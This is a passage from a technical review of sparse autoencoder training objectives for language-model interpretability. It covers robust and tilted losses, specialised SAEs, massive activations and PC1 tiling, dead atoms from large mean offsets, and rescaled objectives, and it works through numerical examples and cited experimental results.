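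The same problem can affect every token at the start of training. If an untrained SAE leaves a residual of 50 on every token, a Welsch loss with $c = 10$ gives each token a weight of about $10^{-11}$, and the SAE barely learns. A researcher could start with a large $c$ and lower it as the reconstruction improves, or train with squared error first and switch to the Welsch loss later.

Statisticians also worry about where to start a redescending fit, but for nearly the opposite reason. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), a review of the field, notes that certain redescending estimates resist high-leverage outliers if they start from an estimate that is already robust. Starting from least squares is risky because the outliers may already have pulled the fit toward themselves. In an SAE, a squared-error start may be what a researcher wants. If the starting dictionary has an atom for B, the residual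 on B's tokens is back to 5 and their weight is 0.78, so training with the Welsch loss will tend to keep the atom. Two SAEs trained with the same loss could therefore differ in whether they have an atom for B only because they started from different dictionaries.

### Setting the outliers aside

A cap on the loss throws away information about the tokens it discounts. One can get the same cap by splitting each activation into a part that the dictionary must explain and an outlier part $s$ that it need not, at a charge for using $s$:

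$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\lVert x - \hat{x} - s\rVert^2 + c\,\lVert s\rVert .$$

If the residual is shorter than $c$, the best $s$ is zero. Otherwise $s$ points along the residual and is shorter by $c$. The total is $\tfrac12c^2 + c(\lVert r\rVert - c)$, which is the Huber loss. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) proves this equivalence for linear regression. It also shows that the estimate becomes redescending when the proportional charge is replaced by a rule that either leaves a residual alone or moves all of it into the outlier part.

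A standard regression test dataset has 75 observations, ten of which are high-leverage outliers. The Huber version missed all ten and flagged four good observations instead, and no setting of the penalty avoided such errors. The all-or-nothing version flagged exactly the ten outliers. A Huber loss is therefore not a reliable defence against high-leverage outliers, and massive activations have high leverage on any atom that fires strongly on them.

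The split lets a researcher inspect the outlier part, which the dictionary did not have to reconstruct. If B is missing from the dictionary and $c = 10$, the outlier part has length 20.4 and points within about 10° of B's direction. A million tokens would contain 100 such vectors, and a simple clustering would find them because they are nearly parallel. A missing C would not show up, because the error it leaves has length 5.4, which is below the threshold. Lowering $c$ far enough to catch C would also put pieces of many ordinary tokens into the outlier part.

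Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, applied this kind of split to non-sparse autoencoders. Their method alternates between training the autoencoder on the data minus the current outlier part and updating the outlier part from whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The autoencoder therefore never receives what the method has set aside. Zhou and Paffenroth criticise correntropy autoencoders, which change only the loss, because they still learn their hidden layer from corrupted inputs. An SAE with a Huber or Welsch loss would have the same weakness, since its encoder receives the whole activation.

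In a set of 4,859 images of the handwritten digit 4 mixed with 265 images of other digits, the method detected the other digits with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.64, against 0.37 for isolation forest, a standard outlier detector. But the penalty for the outlier part was chosen by its F1 score on labelled outliers, and the best setting may be hard to guess without labels.

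The Probabilistic Robust AutoEncoder (Aizenbud, Lindenbaum and Kluger, 2021) learns a gate for each example and drops the example if its squared error exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, which amounts to minimising $\min(\lVert r\rVert^2, \lambda)$. In one test, the data consisted of a few inliers near a ten-dimensional subspace and random outliers in 200 dimensions. Even when 99% of the points were outliers, the method identified the inliers exactly in seven of ten runs.

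The outliers in that result pointed in random directions, so no small set of directions could explain them. But massive activations tend to share a few dimensions, and a rare concept by definition has its own direction. An autoencoder can easily learn outliers like these, after which they no longer look like outliers.

### A guarantee without a robust loss

The best-known result on outliers in sparse dictionary learning uses the ordinary objective, squared error plus an L1 penalty, rather than a robust loss. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) study this objective with the best code for each sample instead of an encoder's output. They prove that if the true atoms are close enough to perpendicular and the samples are sparse and numerous enough, the objective very probably has a local minimum near the true dictionary. This minimum remains when arbitrary outliers are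 added, as long as their total energy is small.

Energy here means squared length. For a dictionary of $N$ atoms and a target distance $\delta$ from the true dictionary, the condition is at best

$$\frac{\text{total squared length of the outliers}}{\text{number of ordinary samples}} \le \frac{\delta^2}{4N}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the true code of an ordinary sample. If outliers of length $a$ make up a small share $p$ of the data, the left-hand side is about $pa^2$, the same quantity that sets a feature's price under squared error.

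With 1,000 atoms and $\delta = 0.1$, the theorem allows the outliers at most 2.5 millionths of the ordinary samples' energy. If the ordinary codes have a mean squared length of 100, outliers like B have 900 millionths, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Gribonval and colleagues also derive a condition on the outliers' unsquared lengths. If the data are noiseless and the atoms span the space, this condition need not become stricter as the target distance shrinks.

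The paper describes the robustness as a "free" side-effect of conditions on the ordinary samples. The number of samples required also grows with the dimension times the cube of the number of atoms. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, that product is about $10^{16}$, far more tokens than anyone trains an SAE on. The theorem also shows only that a good minimum exists, not that training finds it. It is best read as evidence that a few outliers need not ruin a dictionary fitted by squared error, and it gives no reason to expect the dictionary to include the outliers' own directions.

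Some recent SAE papers use "robust" to describe something other than the loss. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes tokens in the text before computing the activations, to discourage shortcuts and feature absorption, but still minimises squared error with an L1 penalty. *EXPOSE* (2026), which uses an SAE to get "domain-robust" representations of tissue images, has the same reconstruction loss.

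### Tilting the average

Capping and amplifying are two ends of one family. The tilted risk of a loss $\ell$ is

$$R_t = \frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t\ell}\right].$$

This becomes the ordinary average as $t$ approaches zero, the largest loss on any token as $t$ goes to infinity, and the smallest as $t$ goes to minus infinity. Its gradient is an average of the tokens' gradients weighted in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$, so badly reconstructed tokens get more weight when $t$ is positive and less when it is negative.

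With squared error as $\ell$ and no sparsity penalty, a negative tilt of $t = -1/c^2$ has exactly the same best dictionary as the Welsch loss. Both maximise the average of $e^{-\lVert r\rVert^2/c^2}$. The Welsch loss with $c = 10$ therefore corresponds to $t = -0.01$. Reversing the sign gives these prices, again with a background of 5:

| Tilt | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = -0.01$ | 0.0995 | 0.010 | 0.00039 |
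| $t = 0$ | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0004 |
| $t = 0.01$ | 0.1005 | 59 | 0.00041 |

A small positive tilt makes B worth nearly 600 times as much as A but does almost nothing for C. The tilt gives more weight to tokens with larger losses, and a rare concept of ordinary size doesn't increase a token's loss much.

The strength of a given tilt also depends on the scale of the activations, because $t$ multiplies a squared length. If the activations become ten times as long, the same $t$ is effectively 100 times as strong.

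### Specialised SAEs for rare concepts

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, trained SAEs with a large positive tilt to find rare concepts. They also tried training an existing SAE further on text from the domain of interest, and they call the result a specialised SAE. The paper presents the two ideas together, but its experiments let us separate them fairly cleanly.

#### Choosing the data

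The main experiment starts from a public SAE for layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2B. The SAE has 16,384 atoms and was trained on general web text. Muhamed and colleagues took 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a seed and used a retrieval model to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in the web corpus. They then trained the SAE for 1,000 more steps on the retrieved text, using squared error plus an L1 penalty as the loss. They also gave a control SAE further training on the whole corpus.

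On held-out physics papers, and on physics questions in a different format, the specialised SAE did less damage to Gemma's predictions at the same sparsity. To look for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each atom most strongly promotes and checked which words from the physics papers appeared on any list. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare words. A word's presence on a list is only indirect evidence that the SAE has a feature for it, but many of the newly covered words were physics terms, as one would hope.

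The formula $pa^2$ shows why this should work. Suppose C fires only in physics text, which makes up 0.1% of the corpus. Training on physics text alone raises C's firing rate $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the loss from omitting C rises from 0.0004 to 0.4. This is well above the 0.1 for omitting A, if A is as common in physics text as elsewhere. Choosing the data multiplies $p$ directly, so it helps a rare concept whatever its activation size $a$.

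The paper's most quoted number also comes from the choice of data. A classifier on top of Pythia-70M had to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training set, every professor was male and every nurse female, so it learned to rely on gender. SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues' work on feature circuits, removes this reliance by switching off the atoms that carry gender information.

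| Atoms used in SHIFT | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| General SAEs | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Specialised SAEs | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAEs, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |

The specialised SAEs were trained further, without tilt, on 8 million tokens that a retriever found using just five biographies. They raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points, but the advantage shrank to half a point after retraining the classifier. Muhamed and colleagues also chose which atoms to remove using labelled data in which gender and profession were unrelated, and such labels may not exist in practice.

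Choosing the data helped more when the original dictionary was too small. Cutting the general SAEs to an eighth of their width lowered accuracy on the worst group to 48.6%, and further training on the retrieved text raised it to 78.8%. With a retrained classifier, accuracy reached 88.5%, compared with 57.1% for the cut-down general SAEs.

#### Adding the tilt

The cleanest test of the tilt alone is a small experiment in which Muhamed and colleagues trained two SAEs with 64 atoms on a one-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. One SAE used the ordinary average and the other used a tilt of $10^9$, and they compared versions with 16 active atoms per token. The tilted SAE had a lower maximum error and a slightly higher average error. Its errors on rare tokens were smaller and varied less.

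This confirms that the tilt does what its formula implies. It is harder to tell whether the tilted SAE recovered more of the model's features. Muhamed and colleagues point out that its atoms were more spread out, with 40 principal components needed to explain the variation among them, compared with 21 for the ordinary SAE. But random directions would be well spread out too. Lower error is not enough to show recovery either. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports synthetic experiments with 256 known features in which SAEs reached very low error while only a small minority of the features had an atom of their own.

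They then added tilts of 500 and $10^9$ to the specialised SAEs for Gemma-2B. Both runs used the same retrieved text as the untilted version, so any difference should come from the loss. Rare words made up a larger share of the words that the tilted SAEs covered, in both physics text and toxic text. However, the comparison rescales each SAE's total coverage to 1, so an SAE could do well on it by covering fewer common words, without covering any more rare ones.

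The two tilts gave overlapping curves on toxic text, which is not surprising. At $t = 500$, a token whose loss is 0.01 below the highest in its batch already gets less than 1% of the highest-loss token's weight. Unless the losses are extremely close together, both settings amount to training only on the highest-loss token in each batch of 4,096.

Explanations of the tilted SAEs' atoms were also more accurate than those for the control or for the specialised SAEs without a tilt. A language model wrote each explanation from the text that most activated the atom, then used it to predict which of ten new passages would activate the atom. But the tilted SAEs' atoms also tended to be broader, and a broad atom may be easier to describe. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the tilt detects more concepts but gives less precise control over each.

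They also argue theoretically that tilting makes codes shorter and therefore easier to interpret. They assume that the data has a common and a rare cluster, and that tilting makes atoms fire much less often on the rare cluster and slightly more often on the common one. In their numerical example, the firing probability rises from 0.1 to 0.12 on 900 common points and falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on 100 rare points. They calculate a saving of 25 bits per atom, but they made an arithmetic error. The increase for each common point is 0.060 bits, not 0.031, so the tilted code is about 1 bit longer. Their general condition for a shorter code is still correct, but the example does not satisfy it.

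### What else is in the tail

A large loss can come from a missing concept, a massive activation or plain noise, and a positive tilt amplifies all of them. This makes it hard to single out a rare concept such as C. With a background of exactly 5 on every token, C becomes worth as much as A at a tilt of about 2.3. But if the background were 5.5 on some tokens, for reasons that no atom could fix, each of those tokens would get about 17 times the weight of a token missing C at the same tilt, and training would mostly follow the noise.

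The same problem is most severe when training on only the worst token in a batch, because a missing feature affects the loss only if it is active on that token. Each step also uses very little of the data, which makes the gradient noisy. Muhamed and colleagues warn that high tilts can make training numerically unstable and slower to converge. On physics text, their tilted SAEs matched the untilted ones in downstream loss only when 85 to 100 atoms were active per token. Outside that range the errors grew, and when very few atoms were active per token, many others stopped firing altogether. Adjusting the L1 penalty during training helped with this.

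Massive activations would dominate a tilted loss at first because they leave the largest residuals. Researchers can partly avoid this by dropping tokens of extreme norm from the training data. Even if they don't, one or two atoms may be enough to reconstruct the massive activations, and the largest errors will then be on other tokens. Noise is a more lasting problem because it has no direction for an atom to learn, and the tilt keeps its weight high throughout training.

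## What massive activations do to dictionaries in practice

Massive activations are the closest real counterpart to feature B, the rare and very large feature. SAEs trained with squared error reconstruct them almost perfectly, but they usually use dozens of atoms that change from one training run to the next.

### Where massive activations come from

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and loosely defined a massive activation as a single value in the residual stream whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These values always appeared in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In some other models, they also appear on words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

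Massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four of them to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.5 to infinity, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. They act as constants that the model depends on, much like the bias term in a linear layer.

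An early MLP block usually produces massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early blocks add them to the residual stream, where they persist because later blocks add only small amounts to them. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

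These MLP blocks multiply two linear functions of their input, so an input that points in a particular direction can produce a very large output. The first token reliably ends up pointing in that direction because it can attend only to itself, which means attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In each of seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar result.

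Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found a simpler trigger in six models, a single coordinate of the MLP block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate was 8.8 on the first token of one example, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When the researchers fed the block random inputs, it produced massive activations if they moved the largest value to this coordinate, but not if they moved it to either of two others. They also report that an approximation in the earlier explanation roughly holds in only one of their six models. The exact mechanism is still in dispute, but both accounts place it in an early MLP block.

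Massive activations cause attention sinks through normalisation. Before each attention block, the model rescales every token's activation to a standard length. If a token has a few enormous values, they take up nearly all of that length, and the rescaled vector is almost the same whatever the token was. Many attention heads learn to attend to this constant vector by default. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* as a way for a head to do almost nothing, because it copies almost no information from the sink token. When they removed the first MLP block's output on the first token of LLaMA3 8B, both the massive activations and the sinks disappeared.

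Sinks can also exist without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation step at the output of each block. Its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 in the ordinary version, but sinks were nearly as common. Massive activations therefore result from particular design choices, though a model trained with those choices comes to depend on them.

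### One direction with nearly all the variance

Massive activations occur in the same few dimensions and in nearly fixed proportions, so the activation vectors of tokens with massive activations point in almost the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that this direction remains stable in the layers after massive activations first appear.

A short argument from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues shows why this direction dominates. Let $M$ be the squared length of one massive token, $R$ the total squared length of all the others, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ that lies along the massive token's direction. The total squared length along that direction is then $M + \alpha R$. The leading direction must hold at least as much, so its share of the total is at least

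$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R},$$

which is close to 1 whenever $M$ is much larger than $R$.

SAE studies usually subtract the mean first, but the result is similar. Suppose 1% of tokens have activation vectors that are 50 times as long as the rest and all point the same way. The variance along their direction is about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 \approx 25$ times the variance of everything else, or 96% of the total.

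Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations across ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They then trained TopK SAEs on these activations with squared error, four times as many atoms as dimensions, and 64 active atoms per token.

With so much variance in one direction, FVU says little about the others. Let $V$ be the total variance and $w_1$ the share of it along PC1. Split the squared error into a part $E_1$ along PC1 and a part $E_\perp$ in all other directions. By Pythagoras's theorem the two parts add up, so

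$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V} = w_1\,\frac{E_1}{w_1 V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_\perp}{(1-w_1)V}.$$

The two fractions on the right are the FVU along PC1 and the FVU outside it, which Delisle and Tan call content FVU. In their SAEs, $E_1$ was less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping it gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

The measured ratios agree with this formula to within 0.2%. Five of the models show how much they vary:

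| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.208 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 | 3.3 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance. But the directions outside PC1 hold only 0.11% of the variance, so missing a third of that adds just 0.04% of the total variance to the error. Judged by FVU, these SAEs look about 180 times as accurate as the ones for Gemma-2-9B, even though they are less accurate outside PC1.

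The Qwen SAE learned some structure outside PC1, despite its content FVU of 0.33. On another sample of tokens, it left 32% of the content variance unexplained, while the best 64 principal components for each token left 47%.

Using the word "content" also assumes that PC1 carries little information. This is a good approximation in Llama-3.1-8B, where replacing each token's PC1 value with the average for its position did not change the model's prediction loss. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so PC1 carries information beyond position in that model.

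### How dozens of atoms share one direction

A single atom along PC1 could reconstruct that direction exactly. So could two atoms tilted to either side of it. Let $v_1$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and take

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v_1 + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v_1 - \sin\theta\, u .$$

If both atoms have the code $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a v_1$. This works for every angle below 90° and every choice of $u$, so infinitely many solutions have zero error. TopK limits how many atoms are active but not how large their codes are, so it doesn't favour any of these solutions as long as two atoms can be active. Delisle and Tan prove this for a signal along a single direction. They call the partly aligned atoms tiles because together they cover PC1.

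Each trained dictionary had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live atoms. Some tiles were as far as 84° from PC1. To test whether an atom was reproducible, Delisle and Tan trained more SAEs from different random starting points and looked in them for an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. Roughly half of all atoms had such a match, but at most 2.6% of the tiles did. Only five of the ten dictionaries contained an atom closely aligned with PC1, and those atoms recurred in every run.

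On large-norm tokens, which make up only 1% to 3% of the data, nearly all the active atoms are tiles. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active atoms on these tokens were at least slightly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A shortage of atoms doesn't seem to be the reason. Doubling the size of the GPT-2 dictionary left the median number of tiles at 64. Halving the active budget to 32 cut the median to 35, while doubling the budget to 128 raised the median only to about 70.

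Tiling also distorts the rankings researchers often use to choose which atoms to study, which are based on how much the language model's prediction loss rises when one atom's code is set to zero. If two tiles are each 60° from PC1, removing one leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as removing both. Three quarters of that error lies along $u$, where the original activation had no component. At 80°, removing one leaves more than eight times as much squared error as removing both.

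Something similar seems to happen in real SAEs. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important atoms had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models by removing only the part of each top atom's contribution perpendicular to PC1. We would expect this if most of the damage came from breaking the cancellation. A researcher who traced a circuit through these atoms would largely be studying artifacts of one training run.

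Not every model or layer has this problem. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 atoms recurred. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% recurred.

### Does the sparsity penalty choose the atoms?

If TopK allows tiling because it doesn't penalize large codes, adding a penalty on their size should reduce the disagreement between runs. Reconstructing a vector of length $a$ with atoms of length one requires codes that add up to at least $a$, and only atoms pointing along the vector reach that minimum. The tilted pair needs codes that add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is $2a$ at 60°. When $a$ is very large, even a weak penalty adds much more to the loss for the tilted pair than for an atom along the vector.

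Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the TopK objective for GPT-2. At the strongest setting in the main test, the share of the top 50 atoms that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction, measured by content FVU, barely changed, and the average number of active atoms fell only from 64 to 63.5. The rise in recurrence is therefore strong evidence that the freedom in code size caused the disagreement.

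The penalty did not replace the tiles with one clean atom. Partly aligned atoms still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number rose from 65 to about 1,300, but most of them now recurred in other runs. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an SAE represents PC1 cleanly. The setting was also fragile, since the same penalty left only 53 live atoms in a separate GPT-2 experiment that limited gradient size.

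Other types of SAE mostly fit this explanation. In the models where PC1 held at least 93% of the variance, the top atoms of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recurred less often than the rest of the dictionary. But in every model tested, 95% to 100% of the top atoms of ordinary L1 SAEs recurred.

Gated SAEs, which leave the final size of the codes unpenalised, gave mixed results. On GPT-2, adding a penalty on those codes raised agreement from 11% to 98%. So although the L1 penalty makes SAEs underestimate features, it also discourages them from building one large signal out of atoms that cancel.

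Another experiment started one atom exactly along PC1 and then trained the TopK SAE as usual. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of top atoms that recurred rose from 5.5% to 68%. But content FVU worsened from 0.149 to 0.165. The dictionary also had about a quarter fewer live atoms, which may explain part of the increase. A researcher who selected the SAE with the lowest squared error would have chosen the one with the tiles.

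### Taking PC1 out of the dictionary

The main repair that Delisle and Tan propose is to subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back after reconstruction. The language model still gets the signal it uses for attention sinks, but the atoms don't have to represent it.

This PC1 bypass greatly improved agreement between runs. In the models where important atoms had recurred across runs less often than other atoms, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 now recurred. Content FVU fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. The damage from inserting the reconstruction into the model also fell, by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by about 11% or less in the others.

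The bypass has a small unfair advantage because it stores one extra number per token. When Delisle and Tan reduced the active budget to 63 to compensate, the improvement in content FVU shrank by 20% to 32% in three models but hardly changed in Qwen-2.5-7B. The gain also extends to tokens without massive activations, which accounted for 84% of it in GPT-2.

Researchers can leave partly aligned atoms out of an existing SAE's importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every atom whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed at most 4% of the live atoms. Of the 50 most important atoms that remained, 77.5% to 96% recurred. This gives a better list of atoms to study without retraining, though it doesn't improve the reconstruction.

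The new lists were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour in some models. The test was to edit five atoms so that the model switched between "is" and "are" when the subject's number changed. With the original top 50, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After the exclusion, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was about 65% with or without the exclusion.

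Several other results did not improve:

- **Concept detection.** In a sparse-probing test, simple classifiers used 20 atoms to label the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text. On average, bypass changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.
- **Agreement across the whole dictionary.** With or without bypass, about 44% to 68% of all atoms recurred.
- **Interpretability.** In a test of how well written descriptions of the top 100 atoms predict where they fire, scores rose in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Scores for randomly chosen atoms changed little.

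The result for concept detection is less surprising because PC1 appears to carry little information about the concepts. Classifiers that used the full activation did equally well after Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from it, while classifiers that used only PC1 did poorly. The atoms for the probes were also selected by how informative they were about the labels, so tiles were unlikely to be selected even without bypass. Bypass mostly corrects which atoms look important, and there is little evidence that it makes the rest of the dictionary more meaningful.

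### Released dictionaries and norm filtering

Many public SAEs avoid the most severe form of the scoring problem because their developers changed the data before training. In the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries, the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05. For the GPT-2 dictionaries, the low ratio depends on measuring error after normalising each token. On the original scale, one of them had a ratio of 10.9. Gemma Scope 2 had a median ratio of 2.1.

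Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, shows what happens when researchers train on one set of tokens and evaluate on another. Its developers removed activations with extreme norms from the training data. Delisle and Tan tested the SAEs with and without those tokens, using their own cut-offs because the developers had not published theirs. In one SAE for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, filtering removed 0.8% of the tokens and had this effect:

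| Tokens in the test | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.225 | 20.8 |
| Without extreme norms | 0.329 | 0.337 |

On all tokens, the SAE's error outside PC1 was about 20 times the error from always predicting the mean. The SAE worked much better on the filtered tokens, yet its overall FVU was higher there.

Norm filtering can be a reasonable choice, but only if the researcher treats the excluded tokens separately. Delisle and Tan trained their own SAEs on filtered data. On ordinary tokens, content FVU improved slightly in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B but got worse in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.28 to 0.34. When they replaced the activations on every token with reconstructions, GPT-2's prediction loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. Keeping the original activations on the extreme tokens should avoid most of that increase.

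Dropping the first token is not always enough. It reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which also has massive activations at later positions.

### Outlier dimensions and dead atoms

A different kind of outlier can stop atoms from being used at all. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studies dimensions that have a large and nearly constant value on every token. A constant value shifts the mean without adding variance, whereas massive activations add a lot of variance because they appear on only a few tokens.

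The shift matters because of how an atom decides whether to fire. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of atom $i$ and $\mu$ the mean activation. Before training, when the biases are zero, the atom's input to the ReLU is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

Suppose one dimension always has a value of 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. If an atom's weight on that dimension is 0.01, the dimension adds 10 to the atom's pre-activation on every token, so the atom always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the dimension subtracts 10 and the atom never fires.

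Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations in each dimension. For random initial weights and roughly normal data, they derive the share of atoms that are dead before training:

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

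Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. $t_k$ determines the threshold for entering the top $k$ and is about 2.42 when 64 of 8,192 atoms can be active. At $\gamma = 15$, the formulas give 39% and 98%. A TopK SAE for AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model with $\gamma$ near 15, did start with 98% of its atoms dead. For ESM3, a protein model with $\gamma$ around 8, the second formula gives 97%, but the measured figure was 83%. One reason for the gap is that real activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which can make some atoms fire that the formula counts as dead.

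Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 when dead atoms were defined as those that were never positive, and 0.89 when they were defined as those that never reached the top $k$. The SAEs had not yet been trained, so the reconstruction loss had no effect on these correlations.

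Training can revive some dead atoms, but slowly. An atom that is never positive gets no gradient of its own, so it can revive only after the SAE's bias $b$ absorbs the mean. The live atoms also learn to reconstruct the mean, which leaves less error to train the bias. In synthetic data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of atoms were still dead after two million steps. An auxiliary loss that trains dead atoms on the residual helped at moderate severity but much less at high severity.

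Mean-centring avoids the delay by setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training starts. It reduced initial deaths from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 atoms also had good matches for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred SAE with four times as many atoms had good matches for 73.

The exception was Evo1, a genomic model in which 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of atoms were still dead at the start after centring. Fixing this required whitening, which equalises the variance across directions. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead atoms on the language models they tested, and centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia. Centring also does not prevent tiling. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training all their SAEs, and the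 tiles still appeared.

### Would another loss avoid this?

Changing the norm would not by itself make the dictionary represent PC1 with a single aligned atom. One aligned atom and two tilted atoms can both reconstruct PC1 perfectly, so any loss that depends only on the residual, whether squared, unsquared or Huber, is the same for both. The loss is also the same whether a mean is stored in the bias or in atoms that fire on every token.

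A different norm could still reduce how much capacity the SAE devotes to PC1. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have very large norms. If these tokens account for all of PC1's variance and the other tokens have similar norms to one another, the large norms must be about 47 times the others. Before the SAE has learned anything, the large-norm tokens would then contribute about 97% of the squared error but only about 40% of the unsquared error. No one seems to have tested whether training on unsquared error produces fewer tiles. With squared error and TopK, the largest signal gets a large share of the SAE's capacity, but nothing in the objective favours representing it with one clean atom.

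## Changing which errors count: normalised, whitened and behaviour-based objectives

Apart from absolute error, the losses so far depend only on the length of the residual, so they penalise errors of the same length equally in every direction. A researcher can also weight some directions more heavily than others, usually by rescaling the activations before training. This rescaling can change the objective as much as a new norm would, even though it looks like routine data preparation.

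### Rescaling the data changes the loss

Suppose a researcher multiplies every activation by a fixed matrix $T$ and trains an SAE on $Tx$ with squared error. If $r$ is the residual in the original coordinates, the SAE minimises the average of

$$\lVert Tr\rVert^2 = r^\top M r, \qquad M = T^\top T .$$

Ordinary squared error is the case $M = I$. For any other $M$, leaving out a feature with direction $f$ adds

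$$p\,a^2 \left(f^\top M f\right)$$

to the loss, so its price now depends on where it points. If $T$ stretches one axis by 10, a feature along that axis becomes 100 times as costly to leave out. The invented feature C (rare and moderate) is 250 times cheaper to omit than A (common and small), so a stretch of about 16 along C's direction would put them level. The unsquared and robust losses barely moved C relative to A.

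$M$ can also vary by token, and it can be zero in some directions. For example, it is zero along the first principal component when the dictionary doesn't have to reconstruct that component. A method can also leave $M$ unchanged and change the encoder's input or how atoms compete to be active.

Scaling the whole dataset by one constant $c$ gives $M = c^2 I$. Anthropic's recipe does this, and Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens software library, describes a setting for normalising activations before they enter the SAE. This scaling changes both the input and the loss, but it multiplies the weight on errors in every direction by the same factor, so its only effect is to change the relative strength of an L1 penalty.

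### Normalising each token

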